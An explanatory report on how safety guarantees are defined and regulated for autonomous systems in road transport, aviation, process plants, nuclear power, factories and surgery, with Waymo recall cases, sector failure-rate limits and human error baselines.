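# Safety guarantees for autonomous systems in transport, manufacturing, energy and surgery

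## Autonomous systems and the meaning of a safety guarantee

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind, and engineers are developing others for factories, power and process plants, and operating theatres. A safety guarantee for such a machine is a claim that a stated harm will not occur, or will occur at no more than a stated rate, under stated conditions.

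The decisions at issue are mostly small and ordinary. A driverless car waiting to turn across traffic has to judge whether the gap before an oncoming van is long enough. A robot arm reaching for a part while a worker leans over the same bench must carry on, slow down or stop. A controller at a chemical plant raises a reactor's temperature to get more product, which also brings the reactor closer to its limit. A surgical robot removing a gallbladder has to close a clip on the duct that drains it, not on the neighbouring duct that carries bile from the liver to the gut. Trained people have usually made these choices, and a wrong one can injure or kill somebody.

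### Automation and autonomy

Machines ran without an operator long before cars used neural networks. London's Docklands Light Railway is one example. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) explain that it is manageable because physical controls keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the movement of trains. Such a railway is an example of automation, because its designers can list nearly everything a train will meet and fix a response in advance.

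Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, reserve the word autonomy for achieving a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the surroundings. They divide it into five functions, and the car at the junction needs all of them, while a thermostat or a lift needs none. Perception turns camera images and other signals into recognised objects, such as the van, a cyclist and a green light. Reflection builds a model of where those objects are and what each might do next. Goal management selects the goals that fit the moment, such as avoiding a collision and clearing the junction. Planning computes the steering, braking and acceleration. Knowledge management maintains the stored knowledge that the other four use, from the top speed of a type of car to concepts that the designers did not foresee. The cycle then repeats, perhaps ten times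 a second.

Sifakis and Harel see a "major gap" between assisting a driver and replacing one. They object to the car industry's six-level scale of driving automation because it makes the progression look gradual. A lane-keeping aid can improve every year and still leave a driver responsible, whereas a driverless car has to handle everything the aid left to the driver.

The size of the gap depends on the surroundings. Engineers call an environment a closed world when they have mapped and modelled all of it, and an open world when unfamiliar obstacles, road conditions and behaviour can turn up. Sifakis and Harel grant that confining a driverless car to one district brings it closer to a closed world, but the district is still not fully closed. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was expanding to 15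 US cities in August 2026, and that its cars kept meeting situations for which they had no scripted response.

Goals are also less precisely defined in an open world. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, a person who sets out to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way. For a machine, designers have to supply either the details or the data from which it can learn them.

### Components that learn

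Traditional safety engineering relies on a specification. An engineer writes down that a valve must open above a certain pressure, a programmer writes the code, and a tester checks the code against the specification. Nobody can write a similar specification for recognising a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers train a neural network on labelled images instead. A loss function measures the network's errors (objects it missed, misidentified or put in the wrong place), and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce the loss. The result is a long list of numbers that contains no statement about pedestrians for a tester to check.

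*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, sets out the consequences. A low loss on the training images does not guarantee a low loss on new ones, and the existing statistical bounds rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. It is also hard to establish which inputs the training covered. Compared pixel by pixel, every image is quite far from every other, so "similar to the training data" has no obvious meaning, and current methods have difficulty recognising that an input is new. The committee gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled a picture of a school bus an ostrich after an alteration too slight for the eye to notice. Networks have improved enormously since AlexNet, but more elaborate alterations of this kind remain difficult to defend against.

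The committee also compares the 5% error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers can achieve in critical subsystems by following safety standards. The comparison is loose, since a car's cameras capture the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and mislabelling one image is not a dangerous failure of the whole car. But the rates differ by a factor of fifty million, so the gap would remain large even after a substantial correction, and the committee considers it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

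### Hazard, risk and operating domain

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reported that the company's recall documents list eight incidents involving its taxis and closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries, but a taxi driving among road workers and their machinery is still a hazard. The risk depends on how often this happens and how severe the harm could be.

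No system is free of risk, so the National Academies' committee counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level of tolerable risk, which is what society accepts in a given context. Engineers cannot set this level by themselves, and it differs between a passenger jet and the same aircraft in military use.

Hazards have to be identified before their risk can be estimated, and open surroundings contain many. Sifakis and Harel cite a catalogue of 176 hazard types in nine categories for autonomous vehicles. The usual way to shorten the list is to restrict the operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which a system is approved. Standards call this the operational design domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), draft UN rules define it as the specific conditions in which the maker intends the system to operate.

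The domain in which an autonomous system is approved to operate can grow or shrink. Waymo reported in a filing with California's utilities commission that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, with additions including San Diego and Sacramento. On 11 November 2026 the same department barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year, as *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) recounts, but city streets remained in the domain.

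A machine's hazards depend on its domain, even when the hardware stays the same. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that would face quite different hazards in a retirement home than in a factory. They also think it unrealistic to assume that a machine will always stay inside its domain, because a sudden rainstorm can take a vehicle outside its approved conditions halfway through a journey. They therefore ask developers to show that the machine also stays safe outside its domain wherever handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

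### The parts of a guarantee

With those terms in place, a full guarantee for the car at the junction might read as follows. The numbers are invented.

> With 95% confidence, the car will have at most one collision that injures someone per million miles. This guarantee covers driving on surface streets inside the mapped area of one named city, at up to 35 miles per hour, without snow or flooding, and with software version 12.

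The claim rules out collisions that cause injury. It does not cover dented bumpers or a car that blocks a fire engine. Its conditions include the speed limit and the software version. The version matters because an update changes the machine, and somebody then has to show that evidence about version 12 still applies to version 13. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three expert workshops, makes the general point that assurance depends on context and is never settled once and for all, so developers should state explicitly what it does not cover.

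The permitted rate needs a unit that fits the work. Miles suit cars; operations suit surgical robots, and hours or years suit a plant.

The confidence level in a safety guarantee describes the evidence for the claimed rate rather than the machine itself. Let λ be the true rate of injury collisions, which nobody can observe directly, and let U be the upper limit that an analyst calculates from test data. If U is a 95% confidence bound, the method used to calculate it would give a value at or above λ in at least 95% of repetitions of the test. Two cars can have the same true rate when only one has driven far enough for an analyst to support a low U.

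Safety requirements are often stated in words rather than numbers. UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). Testing such a requirement statistically requires a specified rate and confidence level, and the numerical targets differ considerably between sectors.

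An absolute guarantee sets the permitted rate of harm at zero, meaning that the harm cannot happen under the stated conditions. It requires proof, and a proof applies to a model of the system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which the system assumes that some properties hold and guarantees others. Suppose an engineer proves that a robot arm always stops before it touches the worker, assuming that the sensors report the worker's position correctly and the brakes deliver their rated force. Even if the proof is correct, those assumptions can fail. If the sensors miss the worker on one approach in 10,000, the proof does not cover that approach, and the guarantee for the real arm is again a probability.

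For any machine with learned parts, Sifakis and Harel propose proving the conventional components correct and assuming that the learned ones are. They add that calling a learned component "correct" would presumably be a statement about probabilities. An absolute guarantee can therefore hold for part of such a machine, but hardly for the whole machine operating in the world.

A probabilistic guarantee is easier to achieve because it permits some harm, but this also makes it harder to accept. Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. If a hypothetical guarantee allowed one injury collision per million miles, a fleet could have 270 of them over that distance without breaking it.

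### Why people demand guarantees

Most software is released with faults that its makers repair later. This practice is poorly suited to machines that move, because a patch can improve future operations but can't undo an injury already caused, such as a bile duct damaged during surgery. Topcu and colleagues write that a software flaw once regarded as just a bug may, in an autonomous system, be a violation of law and morality.

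The problem is worse when many machines are copies of the same system. A human driver's misreading of a row of traffic cones affects only that driver's car, but a fault in an autonomous system can be present in every copy. Each of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 covered all 4,488 cars. An earlier recall in June, also over freeway construction, covered nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that regulators said every car in the June recall had the fault. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault makes many machines, or several backups, fail in the same way.

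An average failure rate can hide the risk of many vehicles failing at once. If 4,488 drivers each have a 1-in-4,488 chance of a dangerous lapse on any given day, they produce about one lapse a day. If 4,488 cars instead share a fault that a rare condition triggers in all of them on one day in 4,488, the average is still one lapse a day, but all 4,488 lapses happen on the same day, about once every twelve years. Real faults lie between these extremes, since a trigger such as a closed lane affects only the cars that drive up to it. Shared faults also make backups less effective. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independently of each other, will both miss one in a million. If they learned from the same images and have the same blind spot, the rate at which both miss could be as high as one in 1,000.

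Shared software also lets a repair reach every car. Waymo finished updating its fleet for one of the November faults, a weakness in following hand signals from police, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. But a repair can fail across the whole fleet. Federal investigators are examining whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

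Some of the errors autonomous systems make are also strange. One Waymo taxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing freeway traffic. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Such errors may be rare, and a machine that makes them may still crash less often than people do, but they matter because the precautions around the machine are designed for human errors. Driving tests do not check whether a candidate can tell the moon from a traffic light, and road crews place cones on the assumption that drivers know what they mean.

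Finally, with the driver's seat empty, there may be nobody in a position to step in. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes", and remote staff do help cars that run into problems. But helping a car that has stopped is different from braking for one in the middle of a junction. Keeping a person in the seat doesn't easily solve the problem either. Sifakis and Harel call human supervision of a car's autopilot a very risky idea, because someone who has to take over needs the information and the time to understand what is going on.

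All this argues for strict demands, but strict demands can also cause harm by keeping safer systems out of use. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, a rule that keeps the cars off the road fails to prevent 82 of every 100 such crashes that human drivers would have over the same distance. (Reimer cautions that the software keeps changing, so the figures partly reflect older versions.) The same problem arises wherever a robot would take over dangerous work. Farrell and colleagues, for example, discuss a robot for routine inspections in radioactive areas of nuclear facilities, where human inspectors receive a dose of radiation. People disagree about how much weight such harms deserve in a decision to deploy early. But demanding a guarantee is different from demanding perfection, since the permitted rate of harm can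 be well above zero and still well below the human rate.

Waymo had years of experience with autonomous freeway driving when it began selling freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, the state wanted the company to demonstrate that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The cars can drive on a freeway, but they lack trusted autonomy there, meaning operation without continuous human supervision, justified by evidence of safety. Farrell and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved", and their case studies range from warehouses to nuclear plants. For cars, robotic arms, plant controllers and surgical robots, the question is what evidence would be enough to remove the human supervisor, and how much of that evidence exists so far.

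## What laws and standards require in each sector

Regulators were setting acceptable failure rates decades before commercial driverless taxis existed. Aviation, process plants and nuclear power have numerical limits. Road rules are mostly qualitative, with one figure in a footnote to EU rules. In factories and operating theatres, the equipment manufacturer largely decides how much risk is acceptable and must then justify that decision.

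### Airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failure conditions by their effect on an aircraft and the people in it. A failure condition is a state that one or more faults or errors can bring about, such as the loss of all braking on landing. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2022), a draft of the agency's guidance to manufacturers, sets out the scale:

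| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

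For these assessments a "small number" of deaths means one, so a second death makes the condition catastrophic.

The limit of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. As the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the final version of the guidance, recounts, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, which gave a limit of one systems accident per ten million hours. To check a design against that limit, engineers would have had to add up the probabilities of every dangerous failure on the aircraft. The regulators considered this impractical. They assumed instead that an airliner has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

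> 1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

These inputs are rough. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, says the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. Ten per cent of that is four per ten million hours, which regulators tightened to one per ten million. The FAA keeps the old values because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is a reasonable basis for keeping the values in aviation but weak support for using them in another sector.

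The limit also applies to each failure condition separately. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a single condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.1 times on average, and 100 such conditions would cause an average of ten catastrophes. The FAA relies on conservative safety assessments to keep the real total well below this, and it states that the limit is not its goal for accident rates.

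A calculation is not enough by itself, because the fail-safe principle also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Designers therefore use backups. If two independent channels each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check the first rate by testing, but never the second. However, the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent, so two perception networks trained on the same images would have trouble qualifying as separate channels.

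Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, so the failure probabilities are of little use in assessing it. Aviation authorities rely instead on development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. The billion-hour target has never been a measured failure rate for an autopilot's software.

### Process plants and reactors

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the highest tolerable risk of death for an individual at about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the law requires an employer to keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth, so staying under the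 upper limit may not be enough to comply.

Engineers use IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, to turn a limit on deaths into a specification for equipment. It defines four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels, for safety functions such as the automatic shutdown that cuts the heat to an overheating chemical reactor.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed (function needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often, or continuously) |
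|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose, for example, that the reactor would overheat dangerously once in ten years, and that one such event in five would kill the worker on duty. Without a shutdown, that worker's risk of death is 1 in 50 per year. The company aims to reduce the risk from this hazard to 1 in 100,000 per year, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit, because the worker faces other hazards too and the law requires further reduction where practicable. To meet that target, the shutdown may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in level 3.

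The integrity level applies to the shutdown function. A learned controller that adjusts the reactor's temperature to improve yield doesn't need an integrity level, provided the shutdown is separate and the calculation doesn't assume that the controller rarely errs. If the controller also performs the shutdown, it must meet level 3. As in aviation, the failure rates apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development methods that get stricter with each level.

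Nuclear regulators limit the expected frequency of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is one such event per 10,000 reactor-years. It derives from a 1986 goal that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal comes to about 5 in 10 million. The commission uses core damage as a stand-in for deaths because it is easier to calculate. International advisers to the nuclear industry have recommended a limit of one event per 100,000 reactor-years for new plants.

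At the US benchmark for core damage, 400 reactors would have one damaged core every 25 years on average. Operators support their figures with probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and combines their probabilities. The result is unreliable if the assessment misses important sequences.

### Roads

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted rules for driverless vehicles in two forms, because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other form, a global technical regulation, comes under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

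Neither form had immediate legal effect. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but a United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation depends on each country's own procedure. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a country that cannot adopt the text must notify the forum and give its reasons. The law firm Sidley predicted in March that the United States would almost certainly not write the text into federal law.

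Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). After the vehicle goes on sale, they must monitor it and report safety problems. The requirements for the driving itself are qualitative and set no permitted collision rate. In the draft that Sidley reviewed, the system "shall not cause a collision" and must aim to reduce the severity of any it can't avoid. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

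Automated driving systems are generally compared with a competent and careful human driver, a standard that manufacturers have wide freedom to interpret. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they define and apply the standard, with no approach presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore win approval with different models of the competent driver, and the approving authority would have to judge whether each was demanding enough. Basic definitions were still under discussion in May 2026. One expert proposed counting animals as road users, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

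The EU's older rules are more specific. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on EU accident data. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it equally rules out unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which mainly adds rules for automated valet parking, left the figure unchanged.

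The 2022 regulation also sets exact conditions for avoiding some collisions. When another vehicle cuts in, the driverless car has to avoid hitting it if the time to collision is above

> v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, β is its maximum braking, ρ is the delay before it brakes and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation assumes 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h the threshold is 1.64 seconds. (The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.) An inspector can test this on a track in an afternoon. The 10⁻⁷ figure would take an enormous amount of driving to check, but it covers situations that nobody thought to write a formula for.

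### The British standard for driverless cars

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A statement of safety principles is to guide that decision, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) published a draft for consultation on 17 June. Under the Act, the principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

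Before the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

Everyone who answered the commissions' consultation wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but respondents disagreed about how much safer. The commissions left that decision to ministers.

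The standards differ more than their wording suggests. Comparison with the average driver is easy to make with statistics, but that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Matching a driver who never causes an accident is a severe standard for a fleet, which can cover more miles in a week than a person does in a lifetime. "Competent and careful" is familiar because British courts already use it to decide whether somebody drove carelessly. But courts apply it to one piece of driving at a time, and it doesn't translate directly into a collision rate.

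The government proposes to require only that self-driving vehicles match careful and competent drivers. It argues that this standard already exceeds average driving, so roads should become safer. It also found no agreed definition of a higher standard. When the department asked what one would look like, many of the behaviours people listed were ones they had also listed for careful and competent driving. A stricter British rule would add to the UN requirements, which the department expects would delay deployment and its safety benefits.

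Opponents consider the careful and competent standard too low. The Department for Transport's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), covers 80 replies to a call for evidence in 2025. Several respondents argued that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft. Others saw no practical way to compare machines with human drivers on the scale required. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. Participants in later public workshops moderately supported it.

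The government's strongest argument is that a standard must be measurable, because inspectors cannot apply one that nobody can define. Its argument about delay is weaker, because stricter rules lead to more deaths only if the vehicles they hold back are safer, which is what authorisation is supposed to establish.

The draft also rejects a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision statistics also arrive only after deployment, too late to inform the authorisation decision.

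The draft has ten principles, most of them about behaviour. Among other things, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, respond to emergency services and stay within their approved limits. Any comparison with human drivers should use data from people who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, so that a vehicle can't appear safe merely by outperforming impaired, distracted or law-breaking drivers. The department reasons that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as such drivers. This inference is plausible for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but weaker for a machine that can drive perfectly in a test and still mistake the moon for a traffic light.

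Other countries are trying to define "careful and competent driver" more exactly. In its work on automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines this as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

### Factories and surgery

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to identify hazards over a machine's whole life, including hazards from behaviour that is designed to change after sale. Manufacturers must remove those hazards by design where possible, guard against the others and warn users about any remaining risks. The regulation does not set a permitted injury rate.

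ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its numerical requirements apply to individual protections. It assigns reliability grades to safety functions such as stopping the arm, and one common grade, performance level d, means between one and ten dangerous failures per ten million hours. The standard also covers force and distance limits for robots that share a workspace with people. It does not set a limit on the number of workers injured, which depends on how often somebody is within reach when a protection fails.

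Standards for surgery set even fewer fixed numerical limits. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the risk of each hazard, reduce it and weigh what remains against the medical benefit. It deliberately specifies no acceptable level, because a complication rate that would be intolerable in a cosmetic procedure may be worth accepting in an operation that saves the patient's life. But this means that the manufacturer of a surgical robot proposes the threshold its own robot must meet, and a regulator's reviewers have to decide whether to accept it.

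### Rules for learned components

Most of these laws and standards were developed for parts with a written specification. Neural networks lack one, and each sector is working around this differently.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on "learning assurance" in 2024. Developers define the operating domain, show that the training and test data represent it, document the training, and check the finished model again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. They also have to set numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data, which the National Academies' committee found hard to guarantee. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this work into formal specifications. A joint committee of two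 standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a companion process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still in draft in 2025. Its first issue covers models that developers train in advance and then freeze, and excludes systems that keep learning in flight.

For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) addresses harm that occurs when nothing has broken, as when a working camera and neural network miss a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the known dangerous ones and test until they can argue that few unknown ones remain. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to machine learning, with requirements for data sets, training and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. Neither document sets an acceptable error rate for a neural network, so manufacturers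 have to derive one from the safety target for the whole vehicle.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI components by whether existing safety methods work for them, need supplementing or do not work at all, but it imposes no duties. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". That wording leaves room for dispute about whether the requirement covers a network that the manufacturer trains and freezes before sale.

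In medicine, updates have been the hardest thing to regulate. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a change plan along with the device, describing the intended modifications, how the company will test them and how they could affect patients. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in September 2024, which do not bind operators. The regulators advise developers to start with established nuclear engineering practice, to match scrutiny to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure, and to design the surrounding system so that the plant stays safe when the AI is wrong.

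### Comparing the requirements

| Sector | Required level | Unit | Proof accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 1 in 1 billion for each catastrophic failure condition; no single failure may cause one | Flight hour | Failure analysis, tests, development assurance for software |
| Process plants | Risk of death below 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public (UK), and as low as reasonably practicable; integrity levels for safety functions | Year for people; demand or hour for equipment | Risk assessment, hardware failure data, prescribed development methods |
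| Nuclear reactors | 1 core-damage event in 10,000 (US benchmark) | Reactor-year | Probabilistic risk assessment, engineering rules |
| Driverless vehicles, UN | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | None | Safety case, audits, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring |
| Driverless vehicles, EU | No more risk than manual driving; 1 death in 10 million suggested | Hour of operation | Safety documentation, audits, scenario tests, reports from service |
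| Driverless vehicles, Britain (draft) | Equivalent to careful and competent drivers | None | Evidence of safe behaviour from simulation, tracks and roads |
| Factory robots | Risk reduced by design and guarding; reliability grades for safety functions | Hour, for the safety functions only | Risk assessment, tests, outside assessment for some learned functions |
| Surgical robots | Remaining risk acceptable against the medical benefit | Set by the manufacturer, often the operation | Risk-management file, tests, clinical evidence |

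The figures in this table are not directly comparable because they count different things. The airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each of an assumed 100 failure conditions, which together allow 10⁻⁷ catastrophic failures per flight hour, the same number as the EU's limit for driverless vehicles. But the airliner figure counts crashes caused by the aircraft's systems, each of which may kill everyone aboard, while the vehicle figure counts deaths from any cause, including those of pedestrians.

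The comparison also depends on the unit. At 500 miles per hour, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows one event in 5 billion miles. For a city taxi averaging 25 miles per hour, the same limit allows one in 250 million miles, which is twenty times looser per mile. A reactor's limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, but it applies to core damage, which need not kill anybody.

Surgical risk is the hardest to convert to an hourly rate. If a surgical robot caused one death in 10,000 one-hour operations, its hourly death rate would be a thousand times the EU's figure for cars. But a patient has the operation once, usually because the alternative is worse, while a commuter may spend 500 hours a year in a car.

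## How safe human operators are

Rules that compare a machine with a person depend on knowing how often people fail, and drivers' failures are the best documented. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts US road deaths that year at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that crashes injured about 74 people per 100 million miles driven in 2024.

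British roads are much safer than American ones. TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports 1,538 deaths in Great Britain in 2025. Traffic was 340 billion vehicle miles in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), and grew 1.9% the following year. The 2025 rate was therefore 0.44 deaths per 100 million miles, two-fifths of the American rate. At 25 miles per hour, the average speed of a city taxi, this is about 1.1 deaths per ten million hours, so ordinary British drivers already come close to the figure in the EU's footnote.

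Death rates depend on seat belt use as well as driving. In 2024, 48% of the people killed in American cars and light trucks were not wearing a seat belt, excluding those whose belt use NHTSA does not know. A driverless taxi service that requires seat belts could therefore have a lower death rate than human drivers without driving any better.

Airline crews have a far better record. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, about one in 5.8 million. That record also depends on autopilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, so nobody can say how safe the two pilots on each flight would be by themselves.

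Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three to five of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, according to a review of about half a million patients by Pucher, Brunt and colleagues (2018). Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 of these injuries and traced 97% of them to misperception, in which the surgeon mistook one duct for another. Poor technique accounted for the other 3%. Steadier robotic hands would therefore prevent very few of these injuries, and a robot working from the same camera image would have to identify the ducts correctly itself.

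For control-room operators, the usual figures are estimates. SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, starts from one error in 100 when an operator diagnoses a fault and one in 1,000 when the operator carries out an action. An analyst then multiplies by factors for the conditions. Barely enough time multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by ten, and high stress doubles it:

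> 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

The same operator can be described as making one wrong diagnosis in five or one in 100, and these are very different benchmarks. The inputs to such figures rely heavily on expert judgement because serious plant emergencies are too rare to supply many observations. A company that claims its controller beats the human error rate is therefore comparing it with a modelled estimate.

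### What the benchmark counts

Even on the roads, where data is plentiful, human drivers' injury crash rate can differ thirteenfold depending on what an analyst counts and where.

| What is counted | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes in police records, whole US, 2024 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles involved in those crashes | 0.93 |
| The same vehicles, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.37 |
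| Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix | 1.95 |
| Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco | 6.71 |

The first three rows are calculated from NHTSA's totals, including a vehicle count that the National Safety Council reproduces. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. A taxi company counts every crash its vehicles have, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The third row assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo makes the same correction for its city benchmarks, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. A rate of two injury crashes per million miles would be slightly higher than the human benchmark in Phoenix but less than a third of the one in San Francisco.

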